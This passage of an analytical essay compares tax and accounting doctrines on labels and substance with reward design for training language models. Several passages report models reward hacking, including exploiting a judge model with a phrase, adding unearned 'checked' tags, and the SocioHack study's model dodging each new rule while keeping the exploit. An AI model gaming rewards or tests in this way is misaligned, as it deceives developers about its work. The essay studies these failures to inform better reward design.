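The binding commitment test is the most predictable and the easiest to avoid, since the parties only need to stay formally free to stop. If Court Holding's shareholders had no obligation to sell, the dividend and the sale would have remained separate under this test. The end result test would treat them as one transaction, but applying it requires proof of what the parties planned.

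Whether a reward applies to each step or to the complete solution matters for models too. Deleting the filler steps from the 39-step solution in Rahman and colleagues' experiment would not change the mathematics, so a reward for the complete solution should be the same with or without them.

### The 2010 statute and its penalties

Until 2010, federal appeals courts disagreed about how to combine the objective and subjective tests. Some required a transaction to pass both, some accepted either, and others weighed a range of factors. Congress settled this in section 7701(o) of the tax code. A transaction or series of transactions now has economic substance only if, apart from federal income tax effects, it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it.

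Congress also added a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax when a transaction fails the economic substance test, or 40% if the taxpayer has not adequately disclosed the relevant facts. Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025) describes this as a strict liability penalty, meaning that good faith is no excuse. The U.S. Tax Court held in Patel's case that taxpayers must make the disclosure with their tax return and give the authorities enough information, not just a clue, to identify the possible dispute.

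Suppose a transaction saves $100 in tax and would certainly fail if anyone examined it. The authorities examine it with probability $d$. If the taxpayer discloses nothing, the expected loss from the false label is $140d$, which exceeds the $100 gain only when $d$ is above 71%. Above that threshold, $f$ exceeds $b$ in the earlier notation. With full disclosure, the expected loss is $120d$.

Disclosure also makes an examination more likely, however. If the chance without disclosure is 30%, disclosing pays only if the chance stays below 35%, because 120 × 0.35 equals 140 × 0.30. A large company that expects an examination every year loses nothing by disclosing, but a small one may be better off keeping quiet. (This ignores interest, legal costs and other penalties.)

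Patel had disclosed too little, and the court upheld the 40% rate for 2014 and 2015. The authorities had given up the higher rate for 2016, and they lost this penalty altogether for 2013 because an official had not obtained a supervisor's approval in the required way. In May 2026, Curtis Kadau, another business owner with microcaptive insurance, also incurred 40% penalties, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026).

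A much larger deduction led to no penalty. In the U.S. Tax Court's *Otay Project LP v. Commissioner* (2026), a property development partnership claimed a deduction of more than $713 million after increasing its basis, the recorded cost that an owner subtracts from the sale price to calculate taxable profit. The court rejected the deduction on two grounds: the partnership had miscalculated the increase, and the restructuring behind it lacked economic substance. PwC's *Tax Court analyzes application of economic substance doctrine* (2026) notes that the court called the transactions between related parties "engineered".

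The partnership avoided penalties because it had relied in good faith on detailed opinions from three firms, as Holland & Knight's *No $713 Million Deduction in Partnership Basis-Shifting Transaction* (2026) explains. Good faith is no defense to the strict-liability penalty, so the court must have excused ordinary penalties. An adviser's approval can still protect a taxpayer from those even when the label turns out to be wrong.

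### When the doctrine is relevant

The two tests in section 7701(o) apply only to a transaction "to which the economic substance doctrine is relevant", and judges must decide relevance as if Congress had never passed the section. The Tax Court and a federal appeals court have read these words differently.

In Patel's case, all 18 participating Tax Court judges agreed that relevance is a separate question that comes before the two tests, because otherwise the word "relevant" would have no function in the statute. They looked at earlier cases and found that courts had often applied the doctrine to insurance. The closest precedent concerned a company that routed premiums through an underfunded subsidiary in Bermuda. They therefore concluded that the doctrine was relevant to Patel's microcaptives.

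The appeals court's case concerned a plan that the telecommunications company Liberty Global had named Project Soy. Current Federal Tax Developments' *The Tenth Circuit Codifies the Reach of the Economic Substance Doctrine* describes the plan's four steps, which took four days in December 2018. The first three generated $4.8 billion of earnings on the books of a Belgian subsidiary. In the fourth, Liberty Global sold the subsidiary to its own British parent. Because of the new earnings, Liberty Global could label its $2.4 billion gain a dividend from a foreign company, and a 2017 law allowed it to deduct such dividends in full. The same law taxed many foreign earnings, but not these, because Liberty Global sold the subsidiary before the last day of the subsidiary's tax year. Liberty Global sued for a refund of about $110 million.

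The taxpayer conceded that the first three steps had not meaningfully changed its economic position and had no substantial purpose apart from tax. It argued only that the economic substance doctrine was not relevant, because each step was a basic business transaction, such as forming a company.

In April 2026, a panel of the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado and several neighboring states, rejected this by two votes to one. The majority treated the four days as a single transaction and held that the doctrine is relevant when taxpayers use the code mechanically to obtain "a benefit not intended by Congress". According to the law firm Davis Polk, the majority dismissed the argument about a separate question as a "red herring" and did not explain how courts should decide relevance in future cases.

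Judge Allison Eid dissented. After surveying the older cases herself, she concluded that the doctrine applies only when there is a dispute about whether the taxpayer has done, in economic substance, what a provision requires. Some provisions reward the form itself, and in her view taxpayers are free to choose when to sell a subsidiary. On August 17, 2026, the full Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case, *Liberty Global v. United States*, though three of the twelve judges voted to rehear it.

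The two approaches would probably lead to the same result in Patel, where the payments failed as insurance even without the doctrine. They could lead to different results for a new kind of transaction, because a judge who follows Patel looks for similar cases, while one who follows Liberty Global can go straight to what Congress intended. The difference may be small, because the Tax Court also said that courts can still find new uses for the doctrine. Davis Polk suggests that the Tax Court could reconcile the decisions by treating congressional intent as the test of whether the doctrine is relevant.

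The tax lawyer Jack Townsend defends the majority in *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (Federal Tax Procedure Blog, 2026). He argues that the real question is whether the older doctrine applies, and that if it does, it is plainly relevant. This reading is simpler, but it makes the word "relevant" almost redundant.

### The British approach

British courts reached a similar position in *Ramsay*, a 1981 House of Lords decision. A farming company with a taxable gain had bought a ready-made scheme that produced a loss to set against it, along with an equal gain that was supposed to be exempt from tax. The Lords considered the steps together and found that they canceled out, so the company had no real loss to deduct.

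In later decisions, judges treat *Ramsay* as a way of reading statutes. They work out what kind of transaction a provision was meant to cover, then look at the facts realistically to see whether they fit. The provision's purpose determines how much economic substance it requires, so judges don't decide separately whether substance is relevant.

Parliament added a general anti-abuse rule in 2013. It applies if a tax advantage was a main purpose of an arrangement and nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action under the relevant tax provisions. The tax authority has to prove this, and must first consult an independent advisory panel. Since 2016 the penalty has been 60% of the tax advantage. The rule is therefore harder for the authority to apply than the American one, but the taxpayer pays a larger penalty when it does apply.

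### Objections to looking past the form

Many textualists, who hold that judges should apply the words of a statute as written, object to the whole approach. Justice William Douglas made their case in his *Knetsch* dissent, which two other justices joined. He argued that the insurance company was real, that Texas law allowed its loans, and that people may deduct the interest when they borrow at 5% or 6% to buy securities that pay very little. Congress had withdrawn the deduction for contracts like Knetsch's only if they dated from after March 1, 1954, and his was older. "The remedy is legislative", Douglas wrote. The majority replied that the 1954 provision concerned interest on real debts, so its starting date did not protect sham ones.

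A second complaint is uncertainty. Alston & Bird's *Liberty Global* (2026) warns that the Tenth Circuit's approach creates risk for anyone whose planning relies on the literal operation of detailed provisions. Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* reports one industry group's argument that strict-liability penalties are unfair when taxpayers cannot know the standard in advance. This concern is serious while two courts describe the threshold differently. It is weaker in Patel's case, because his nephew, a tax attorney, had warned him of growing scrutiny before Patel set up his second microcaptive.

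Uncertainty also gives officials more discretion. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, quotes Eid's remark that the majority gave the government "a blank check" to attack transactions it does not like. But the government still has to persuade a judge, and it can fail. A district court in Michigan found economic substance in the drug company Perrigo's transfer of its rights in a generic medicine to an Israeli affiliate. EY (2026) reports that the court approved a refund of $89.2 million and that the case is now before another appeals court.

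The main reply to all three objections is that legislators cannot foresee every arrangement. In 1942 Congress denied the interest deduction to people who borrowed to buy certain life insurance policies. The provision did not mention annuities, so a few insurance companies began to sell them. Congress did not respond until 1954. With Project Soy, the Treasury wrote a specific rule to close the gap, but the trial court struck it down because officials had skipped the required public consultation. Lyu and colleagues saw the same pattern in training, where the model found another exploit each time they blocked one with a rule.

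A general standard avoids this problem, but it requires someone to establish the facts of each case. Patel's dispute reached the Tax Court in 2017, and the court did not decide on the penalties until November 2025.

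## When the law lets the label stand

Courts sometimes accept a declared form that has no economic substance. US appeals courts did so in two disputes over retirement accounts because Congress had made the tax benefit depend on the form itself.

### Benefits attached to the form

A Roth IRA is an American retirement account for money on which the owner has already paid tax. The owner pays no tax on investment growth in the account or on withdrawals in retirement, so Congress limits contributions. In 2008 the limit was $5,000, and single people who earned more than $116,000 could contribute nothing.

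The Sixth Circuit's *Summa Holdings v. Comm'r of Internal Revenue* (2017) concerned two brothers, James and Clement Benenson, who each earned over $500,000 in 2008. Their family controlled Summa Holdings, a group of manufacturers with export sales. Congress lets exporters set up a domestic international sales corporation, or DISC, and pay it tax-deductible "commissions", even if the DISC is a shell company that does no work.

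In 2001 each brother's Roth IRA paid $1,500 for shares in a new DISC. Summa Holdings paid commissions to the DISC, which passed them to a holding company as dividends. The holding company paid 33% tax and sent the rest to the two accounts. By the end of 2008 the family had moved about $5.2 million out of Summa Holdings this way, and each account held more than $3 million.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) relabeled the 2008 payments as dividends to Summa's main shareholders, followed by contributions that exceeded the brothers' limit of zero. The Tax Court agreed, but the Sixth Circuit reversed. It explained that words such as "income" and "reorganization" refer to real economic activity, so a court must look at what the taxpayer did, which is why Gregory and Knetsch lost. By contrast, Congress invented the DISC, and the court called DISCs "all form and no substance", so a DISC with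 no substance is still a genuine DISC.

The opinion uses a comparison from the law professor Joseph Isenbergh. Someone who calls a dog a cow to collect a subsidy for cows has no claim to it, but someone who buys cows only for the subsidy does own cows. Objecting to paying the cow owner means objecting to the subsidy itself.

The IRS also argued that when two routes lead to the same result, it may tax the cheaper route as if the taxpayer had taken the more expensive one. It relied on *Court Holding*, the case about the company that gave an asset to its shareholders just before they sold it. The Sixth Circuit found that reading too broad. The court knew of no case in which the IRS had used such a power to lower anyone's tax, and it left it to Congress to close any gap.

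The Ninth Circuit's *Mazzei v. CIR* (2021) involved a similar shell for exporters, the foreign sales corporation (FSC), which Congress repealed in 2000. Three members of the Mazzei family, who made irrigation equipment, had their Roth IRAs buy an FSC for $500. By March 2002, the FSC had paid those accounts $533,057 in dividends. The contracts gave the family's company the "final decision" on whether the FSC had promoted a sale and so earned a commission.

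The Tax Court held by 12 votes to 4 that the family members were the real owners of the FSC, because their accounts had put almost nothing at risk. The Ninth Circuit replied that by this reasoning nobody could own an FSC, since Congress had designed it to run without capital or work. It conceded that the IRS would have won easily if the family had used an ordinary company. In 2012 the Tax Court had ruled against taxpayers whose Roth IRAs owned ordinary companies that collected fees for services they never performed. The money moved in much the same way in both cases, but Congress had authorized commissions for no work only for special shell companies such as the FSC.

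A developer can also reward form when they want form. A JSON object that another program can read is a real cow in Isenbergh's sense, meaning it is what its label says, even if the model produces it only for the reward. The "checked" tag can be a dog called a cow, because the recalculation it refers to may not have happened.

Developers have less reason than judges to tolerate a badly written benefit. The Sixth Circuit deferred to Congress because courts may not rewrite statutes, but a developer can quickly rewrite a reward. If valid JSON receives too much reward, the developer can lower its weight instead of using a judge model to estimate which valid objects deserve less.

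### Labels that bind their author

In 1959 a finance company called Thrift offered $374 a share for a small loan business in Butler, Pennsylvania. The contract assigned $222 to the shares and $152 to the sellers' promise not to compete. Thrift could deduct the $152 over several years, and it had raised its offer so that the sellers would share the saving. The sellers owed tax on the $152 at the higher rates for ordinary income, but they reported the whole price as a capital gain. They argued that the promise was worth nothing because they were in no position to compete.

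The Tax Court accepted their account of the facts. In *Commissioner v. Danielson* (1967), the Third Circuit accepted it too but still held them to the contract. Under the Danielson rule, taxpayers can escape the tax consequences of their own agreement only with proof that would change or void it between the parties, such as evidence of fraud or duress. Without this rule, the sellers would keep the higher price without paying the tax that came with it, and Thrift might lose deductions it had paid for. The IRS would also have to litigate against both sides to collect the tax once.

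The rule does not bind the IRS, which may still disregard the form. The court thought this fair because taxpayers choose the form.

The Third Circuit's *Tseytin v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2017) shows how strict the rule can be. Michael Tseytin owned 75% of a company that ran most of Russia's Pizza Hut and KFC restaurants. To sell the whole company for nearly $54 million, he bought the other 25% for $14 million and passed those shares on to the buyer within weeks. He said he had only been a go-between, but under his contract he bought the shares for his "own account", so he owed tax as the owner of all the shares. Tseytin objected that taxing him did not serve the rule's purpose. The court answered that a bright-line rule stays predictable only if judges apply it without reconsidering its purpose in each case.

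Some courts are less strict and let taxpayers contradict a contract's description of a deal if they have strong proof that the description was wrong. In 1972, the First Circuit saw no reason to adopt the stricter rule. Freeman Law's *Danielson Rule* summarizes a 2020 dispute over a partnership loss in which the Tax Court still applied the stricter rule.

Training software can hold a model to its declared mode by enforcing the mode's limits, for example with a token cap that cuts off non-thinking answers. Nobody then has to check whether the label is true, and a false label earns less reward than a true one because the cap stops long reasoning before it reaches a result. A checker that reads only the first boxed result has a similar effect, since the model cannot offer three answers and get credit for the best.

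Binding a model to its label makes no allowance for honest mistakes. A model that mistakes a difficult problem for an easy one gets cut off, much as Tseytin was held to a poorly structured deal. This wrongs nobody in training, and it may even teach the model to judge difficulty better. A more serious limit is that software can enforce only labels about what comes next. It can't enforce a closing "checked" tag, because the tag describes text the model has already written.

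### Letting firms choose their label

The United States taxes a corporation's profits once when the company earns them and again when shareholders receive dividends. It taxes a partnership's profits only once, as the partners' income. Until 1997, the IRS classified unincorporated firms by comparing their legal features, such as whether the owners were protected from the firm's debts, with those of a typical corporation.

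State legislatures then made the features easy to rearrange. Almost every state allowed limited liability companies, which protect all their owners from liability and could still qualify as partnerships for tax. The IRS's *Simplification of Entity Classification Rules* (1996), a proposal to replace the old test, conceded that firms could obtain partnership treatment for an organization "virtually indistinguishable from a corporation". Small firms often could not afford the legal work this required. The IRS had also issued 17 rulings on the company laws of individual states.

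The IRS's final rules, which took effect in January 1997, let most unincorporated firms choose their tax classification by filing a form, so lawyers call the rules "check-the-box". A firm with two or more owners can elect to be taxed as a partnership or a corporation. A firm with one owner can elect to be taxed as a corporation or to have the IRS disregard it, which means the IRS taxes its business as part of the owner's. A firm that files nothing gets the classification the IRS expected it to want. A firm that changes its classification by election must usually wait 60 months before changing it again. Companies incorporated under state law, insurers, most publicly traded firms and certain types of foreign company cannot choose.

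This worked well within the United States. Shaviro (2021), a tax scholar, calls it "a completely uncontroversial simplification", because the old rules required tedious paperwork yet left the choice nearly free.

The same choice enabled large-scale tax avoidance across borders. Altshuler (2023) explains in *Tax Planning and Multinational Behavior* that the United States at that time taxed most foreign profits only when a company brought them home, but immediately taxed certain payments between foreign affiliates in different countries, including interest. Suppose an affiliate in a country with a 40% tax pays $10 million of interest to an affiliate in a country with a 5% tax. The group saves $4 million in the first country and owes $0.5 million in the second, but the immediate American tax on the interest could eliminate the $3.5 million gain.

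Check-the-box offered a way around that tax. If the group elected to treat the borrower as part of the lender, the two counted as one company under American tax rules, so there was no interest payment to tax. The first country still treated them as two companies and allowed the deduction. Altshuler calls such a firm a hybrid entity, because one country treats it as a corporation and another does not. *Best laid plans*, from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, describes how the rules encouraged these structures.

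The economists Altshuler and Grubert estimate that by 2002 American companies were saving about $7 billion a year, or about 15% of their foreign tax burden, through more aggressive planning of this kind. Much of the loss therefore fell on other governments. The IRS had promised in 1996 to monitor international uses of the new freedom, but the Congressional Research Service describes the effects abroad as "unintended consequences".

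A developer who cannot check whether a label is true can likewise stop rewarding it. The arithmetic model could still write "checked" or leave it out, but the tag would not add to the reward. The developer must also make sure that no other part of the reward depends on the tag. A judge model that scores the same answers for clarity or reliability may give higher scores to those that contain "checked", which would restore the bonus. Deleting the tag before the judge model scores the answer would prevent this.

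### What rules and standards cost

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares two ways of writing law. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles in advance what the law permits. A standard, such as a duty to drive safely, leaves much of that decision to whoever applies it later. Rules generally cost more to write, and standards cost more to apply. If writing costs $W$ and each application costs $a$, then $n$ cases cost $W + na$ in total. With subscripts $r$ for the rule and $s$ for the standard, the rule is cheaper when

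$$n > \frac{W_r - W_s}{a_s - a_r}$$

Suppose a program that checks a label costs $5,000 to write and almost nothing to run. Instructions for a judge model cost $200 to write, and each judgment costs one cent. The program becomes cheaper overall after 480,000 answers, which a training run with 4,096 answers per step reaches in 118 steps.

David Weisbach's *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) explains why this calculation can mislead in tax. Rule-writers concentrate on common transactions and accept that a simple rule will treat some rare ones wrongly. Taxpayers then seek out the rare transactions that the rule undertaxes, and those become common. Legislators must add rules for arrangements that would hardly exist without the first rule. A standard, such as the economic substance test in section 7701(o), lets them deny the benefit without describing every arrangement in advance.

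A model in training adapts in a similar way. If it finds a way around the program every 50 steps, and each repair costs another $5,000, the judge model is cheaper, at about $2,050 for the same 50 steps. These figures are illustrative and leave out the cost of the judge's mistakes.

### How a policy differs from a taxpayer

Critics of the economic substance doctrine object that it can penalize people who could not have known the standard in advance. This matters because people commit money based on the law as they understand it. A model in training has no such reliance interest. If a developer decides halfway through training that a certain trick now counts as a fault, the next updates make the trick less likely, and the model loses no investment. People who use the model's answers may have relied on its labels, as Thrift relied on the contract, but they benefit from having false labels corrected.

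A penalty in training also doesn't have to be anticipated to have an effect, because it directly lowers the probability of the answer that received it. A vague standard deters taxpayers only if they expect it to apply to them. The drawback is that training can directly penalize only what the model has already written, whereas a business owner can read about Patel's 40% penalty and abandon a similar plan without trying it.

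Timing also matters more in training than in tax law. The Tax Court could penalize Patel about a decade after the tax years in question. GRPO learns from recently sampled answers, so a penalty that arrives hundreds of steps later has little effect.

When a standard is used in training, its weak point is the judge that applies it. A tax judge hears arguments from both sides, and a higher court can reverse the decision. A judge model scores thousands of answers per step, usually with no one arguing against them, and training reinforces whatever it wrongly accepts. Zhao and colleagues' model exploited such a judge with the words "Thought Process:". Replacing a rule with a standard may therefore just lead the model to exploit the judge's errors instead of the rule's wording.

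### Training models inside simulated regulations

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) examines what models do when their reward depends on written regulations. Its test, SocioHack, has 72 simulated environments. For 32, the researchers took real regulations and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. They planted loopholes in another 20, then rewrote those as fictional worlds to make the remaining 20.

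The model being trained, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the regulation and the scoring criteria and wrote a plan. Its instructions did not tell it to look for loopholes. A second model translated the plan into actions, simulated the results and scored them. Plans that broke a rule added during training received no reward, and other plans received more reward for higher scores. After each round, the software added a rule to the prompt against each successful exploit.

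In the airline environment, the reward rose with every dollar a traveler saved. The model recommended hidden-city ticketing, booking a cheaper flight to a farther city and getting off at the connection. The ticket is a declared label because it names a destination the traveler does not intend to reach. The model also advised taking only carry-on luggage, because checked bags would go on to the named city, and keeping frequent flyer accounts off such bookings. The model's plan matched nine of the ten amendments the researchers had removed.

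The table gives the share of known loopholes that each method found. All the methods could generate the same number of plans.

| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Fictional versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| Sampling many plans, no training | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Prompting with the growing list of rules, no training | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
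| Evolutionary search over prompts, no training | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |

Training helped on the real regulations, where 90.9% of the trained model's strategies matched a removed amendment, compared with 84.3% for plain sampling. But the original model could already find over half of the loopholes. Its pretraining data probably described some of them, since hidden-city ticketing is well known. On the fictional versions, where such knowledge would help less, training did worse than plain sampling.

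Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring criteria by factors of up to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. A likely reason is that a plan just outside a prohibition incurs no penalty, so increasing the penalty doesn't change the plan's score.

They also extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five environments. Scores leveled off early, but the model kept finding loopholes. In the environments on drug patents and credit cards, later plans followed the wording of the new rules while keeping the underlying exploit. Many of those rules prohibited the visible features of an exploit but not the mechanism that made it profitable. When asked to review its own strategies, the model flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative, so its judgment was a poor substitute for a general standard.

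Because a model scored the plans, some of the apparent loopholes could have been errors in the simulator. Human reviewers accepted 89.8% of the simulator's translations of plans into actions. The trained model could not reliably predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher, which suggests that it was mostly exploiting the regulations rather than flaws in the simulator. The judge that matched strategies to amendments agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 pairs.

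SocioHack supports Weisbach's point that adding narrow rules one at a time encourages new arrangements just outside them. It does not show that a general standard would work better, because Liu and colleagues did not train a model against one. They suggest using the same kind of search to test a regulation before it takes effect. A developer could test a draft reward the same way, by training a small model on it and reading the highest-scoring answers before the main run.

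## What firms do when a classification decides the outcome

Weisbach expected taxpayers to shift to transactions that a simple rule undertaxes. Companies do much the same in their accounts, and researchers can sometimes use their published figures and tax returns to measure how much of the response is relabeling.

A company that borrows $10 million to buy a machine reports a $10 million debt in its accounts, and its bank may have the right to demand early repayment if total debt passes an agreed limit. If the company can get the same machine under a contract that doesn't count as debt, it stays further below the limit.

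How a company classifies a cost can matter even when its total profit stays the same. Suppose a company has sales of $100 million and running costs of $80 million, and it calls $5 million of those costs a one-off expense. Its profit is still $20 million, but an investor who ignores one-off items sees $25 million. McVay (2006) calls this classification shifting. Investors seem to give different weights to different lines of the income statement, and McVay notes that the shifting would be pointless if they looked only at total earnings.

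### Leases just under the limit

For about four decades, US accounting rules divided leases into two kinds. A capital lease counted as a purchase on credit, so the lessee (the company renting the asset) recorded the asset and a debt. An operating lease counted as rent, and the lessee mentioned the future payments only in the notes to its accounts.

A lease was a capital lease if it passed ownership to the lessee or let the lessee buy the asset cheaply at the end. It was also a capital lease if it met either of two numerical tests:

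- It lasted at least 75% of the asset's useful life.
- The present value of the payments, meaning what they were worth at the start of the lease, was at least 90% of the asset's value.

A seven-year lease on a $1 million machine that lasts ten years covers 70% of the machine's life, so only the 90% test matters. With payments at the end of each year and an interest rate of 6%, two nearly identical contracts produce very different accounts.

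| Annual payment | Present value | Share of the machine's value | Debt recorded under the old rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| $161,300 | $900,400 | 90% | $900,400 |
| $159,400 | $889,800 | 89% | none |

A lessor that gave up $1,900 a year, or 1.2% of the rent, could keep almost $890,000 of debt off the lessee's balance sheet. Leasing companies commonly designed contracts to stay just under 90%. The label "operating lease" was correct under the rule, but a lender could learn very little from it about how much the lessee owed.

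In 2016 the International Accounting Standards Board replaced these rules with IFRS 16, and the US Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) replaced them with ASC 842. Most listed companies adopted the new standards in 2019. Under both, a lessee records an asset and a liability for nearly every lease longer than 12 months, so either contract in the table now adds about $0.9 million to the lessee's liabilities.

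IFRS 16 abolished the two categories for lessees. ASC 842 kept them, but they now mainly affect when the lessee records the expense. If the second contract counted as a purchase on credit, the first year's expense would be about $180,500 ($53,400 in interest and $127,100 for the use of the machine). As an operating lease it is $159,400, though the total over seven years is the same. The label therefore still matters a little to a company that wants higher profits early on, and the exemption for short leases gives companies a new reason to write 12-month contracts.

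The standard-setters removed most of what the lessee gained from the label, rather than trying to identify leases that were effectively purchases.

### Repo 105

Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008, used a label to make its debts look smaller at the end of each quarter. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010), written for the bankruptcy court, gives the details.

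Banks often borrow for a few days through repurchase agreements, or repos. The bank hands over securities, receives cash, and agrees to take them back later for the same cash plus interest. This is a loan, so the securities stay on the bank's balance sheet and the cash it owes appears as a debt. In a Repo 105 transaction, Lehman handed over at least $105 of bonds, or at least $108 of shares, for every $100 of cash. It recorded a sale, even though it had agreed to take the securities back, usually after seven to ten days.

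The extra $5 mattered because accounting rules required a bank to keep the securities on its books if it kept effective control of them. Control depended partly on whether the bank received enough cash to buy identical securities if the other party failed to return them. According to Kroll's *FASB Amends Accounting for Repurchase Agreements*, accountants accepted cash worth 98% to 102% of the securities as enough. Lehman received $100 for every $105 of bonds, or about 95%, which gave it grounds to treat the transaction as a sale.

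A sale only replaces securities with cash, so Lehman reduced its total assets by using the cash to pay off other debts. If a bank has $400 billion of assets and $20 billion of its owners' money, its assets are 20 times its equity. If it moves $50 billion of securities through Repo 105 and repays debts with the cash, the ratio falls to 17.5. A few days into the new quarter, Lehman borrowed money, took the securities back and returned to its earlier position.

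| End of quarter | Repo 105 transactions | Cash Lehman reported |
|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | $7.3 billion |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | $7.6 billion |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | $6.5 billion |

Valukas cites the last column as evidence that Lehman had used the borrowed cash to repay other debts. Lehman's ordinary repos also fell sharply on the same dates, as would be expected if the bank was replacing loans that counted as debt with loans that did not.

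Repo 105 would look weak on both economic position and purpose by the standards US courts apply in tax cases. It cost Lehman more than an ordinary repo, and Martin Kelly, a former financial controller, told Valukas that its only purpose was to shrink the balance sheet. Lehman could not find an American law firm that would approve treating it as a true sale, so it relied on an opinion from a firm in London.

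Valukas saw no need to decide whether Lehman had technically followed the accounting rule, because Lehman had never disclosed Repo 105 and had stated in its accounts that it treated repos as borrowing. An investor who knew about Repo 105 could have added the $50 billion back.

In April 2011, FASB (2011) removed the bank's ability to buy replacement securities from the test of effective control, so handing over an extra $5 no longer changes the label. *FASB Changes Rules for Lehman-like Repo Agreements*, in Accounting Today, connects the change to Lehman. But the update covered only agreements to take securities back before they mature. Until FASB changed the rules again in 2014, banks could still record some repos that lasted until maturity as sales.

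### The standard companies actually meet

Leases and repos both had a numerical threshold, with a preferred category on one side of it. Dye (2002), in *Classifications Manipulation and Nash Accounting Standards*, gives a general model of this situation. In the model, a report can put a company in one of two categories, and companies prefer one of them. An accounting standard sets the requirements for the preferred category, and companies can manipulate what they report to meet them.

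The result is a gap between the official standard and a "shadow standard", the one that companies actually meet. A simplified version shows where the gap comes from. Suppose a company's true value on some measure is $x$ and the official threshold is $T$. The preferred category is worth $b$ to the company, and raising the reported value costs $k$ per unit. A company below the threshold gains from manipulation if $k(T-x) < b$. The lowest true value that qualifies is therefore

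$$S = T - \frac{b}{k}$$

If the official threshold is 60, the category is worth 20 and each unit of manipulation costs 2, companies will manipulate by up to 10 units, so the shadow standard is 50. Companies with true values between 50 and 60 all report 60. Those above 60 have no reason to manipulate, and those below 50 would spend more than the category is worth. In Kartik's model of graded reports, a reader can subtract the exaggeration, but here a reader cannot tell which of the companies reporting 60 really have that value.

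A standard-setter who wants the shadow standard at 60 and knows $b$ and $k$ can set the official threshold at 70. But a company with a true value of 65 then has to spend 10 on manipulation to get a category it deserves. A standard-setter who knows less may need several attempts. If a higher threshold makes the category more prestigious, the category's value might rise from 20 to 24. The gap then grows from 10 to 12, the shadow standard falls to 58, and the official threshold has to rise again. Dye also studies when standards creep during such a contest, and how standard-setters who understand companies' circumstances differ from those who don't.

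When a program only checks for a tag, $k$ is close to zero, so the shadow standard has no lower limit and every answer qualifies. A reward for at least 300 words of reasoning would have a higher $k$ if padding sometimes pushed an answer past its length limit, but it would still produce many answers of just over 300 words.

### Research spending in China

A pile-up of companies at a threshold shows that they responded to it, but not whether they changed what they do or only what they report. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) separates the two responses in a program that cut taxes for companies that reported enough research and development (R&D). It uses tax records covering about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011.

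After a reform in 2008, a qualifying company paid 15% tax on its profits instead of the usual 25%. Its R&D had to reach a minimum share of sales, which depended on the company's size:

| Annual sales | Minimum R&D, as a share of sales |
|---|---|
| Below 50 million yuan | 6% |
| 50 to 200 million yuan | 4% |
| Above 200 million yuan | 3% |

It also had to employ enough graduates, sell enough high-tech products and pass a special audit.

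Because the lower rate applied to all profits, a company just below the threshold could save a lot of tax by reporting slightly more R&D. Suppose a company has sales of 300 million yuan, taxable profits of 30 million, and R&D equal to 2.5% of sales. Reporting another 1.5 million of R&D takes it to 3% and saves about 3 million in tax. The company would gain even if the extra research were useless. It would gain more by relabeling 1.5 million it already spends on something else, unless the risk of punishment outweighed the extra gain.

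In 2011, companies in each size group clustered at their own threshold and not at the other two. Large foreign-owned companies, which already paid low taxes before 2008, did not cluster at the old threshold of 5%. After the reform ended their special rates, they clustered at 3%. These patterns show that the tax cut caused the clustering.

Chen and colleagues looked for relabeling in the administrative expenses of Chinese companies, which include R&D along with office salaries, business travel and equipment. A company that does more research has no obvious reason to spend less on the other items, but if it relabels office costs as research, its reported spending on those items must fall by the amount it relabels.

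Other administrative expenses fell abruptly at the thresholds, by 0.8% of sales for large companies, 1.3% for medium ones and 1.4% for small ones. For large companies, the drop equaled about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. Each group's expenses fell only at its own threshold. Chen and colleagues found no sign that companies understated their sales to raise the R&D share, or that they took the money from costs outside the administrative category.

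These drops don't directly measure relabeling, because companies that choose to qualify differ from those that stay below the threshold. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each company chooses between doing more research, relabeling other costs as R&D, and not qualifying. They fitted it to the large companies, which do more than 80% of the R&D. They estimate that relabeling accounts for 24.2% of reported R&D on average, with 4.3% for a company at the tenth percentile and 42.3% for one at the ninetieth. Companies that found real research difficult relabeled more.

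The program also produced real research. Among companies that responded to it, the median increase in real R&D was 16.4%.

A rough calculation suggests that relabeling made up a much larger share of the increase in reported R&D than of the total. The increase is the more relevant figure for judging the tax cut's effect. A company that reports exactly 3% of sales as R&D, of which 24.2% is relabeled, really spends 2.27%. If that is 16.4% more than before, it used to spend 1.95%. Its reported R&D has then risen by 1.05 percentage points but its real R&D by only 0.32, so about 70% of the increase is relabeling. This calculation combines an average with a median, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

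Other administrative expenses can also fall for reasons besides relabeling. The tax cut may have led companies to shift resources from administration to research, or to correctly report research they had previously recorded as office costs. Chen and colleagues repeated the estimation assuming that a quarter of the drop was not due to relabeling. The estimated cost of relabeling rose slightly and the other estimates barely changed. The relabeled share would be more sensitive to a larger error, since the estimated cost of relabeling depends mainly on the size of the drop.

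In their simulations, a larger tax cut increased both research and relabeling. With a threshold of 6%, lowering the special tax rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabeled share by almost 10 percentage points. They also found that where relabeling is common, a threshold can produce research at lower cost than an ordinary tax credit, because officials can concentrate their checks on fewer companies.

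### Dependents who disappeared from tax returns

American taxpayers could once reduce their taxable income by listing a child as a dependent without proof that the child existed. Starting with returns for 1987, they had to give Social Security numbers for dependents. The rule made false claims harder but did not change how many children people had.

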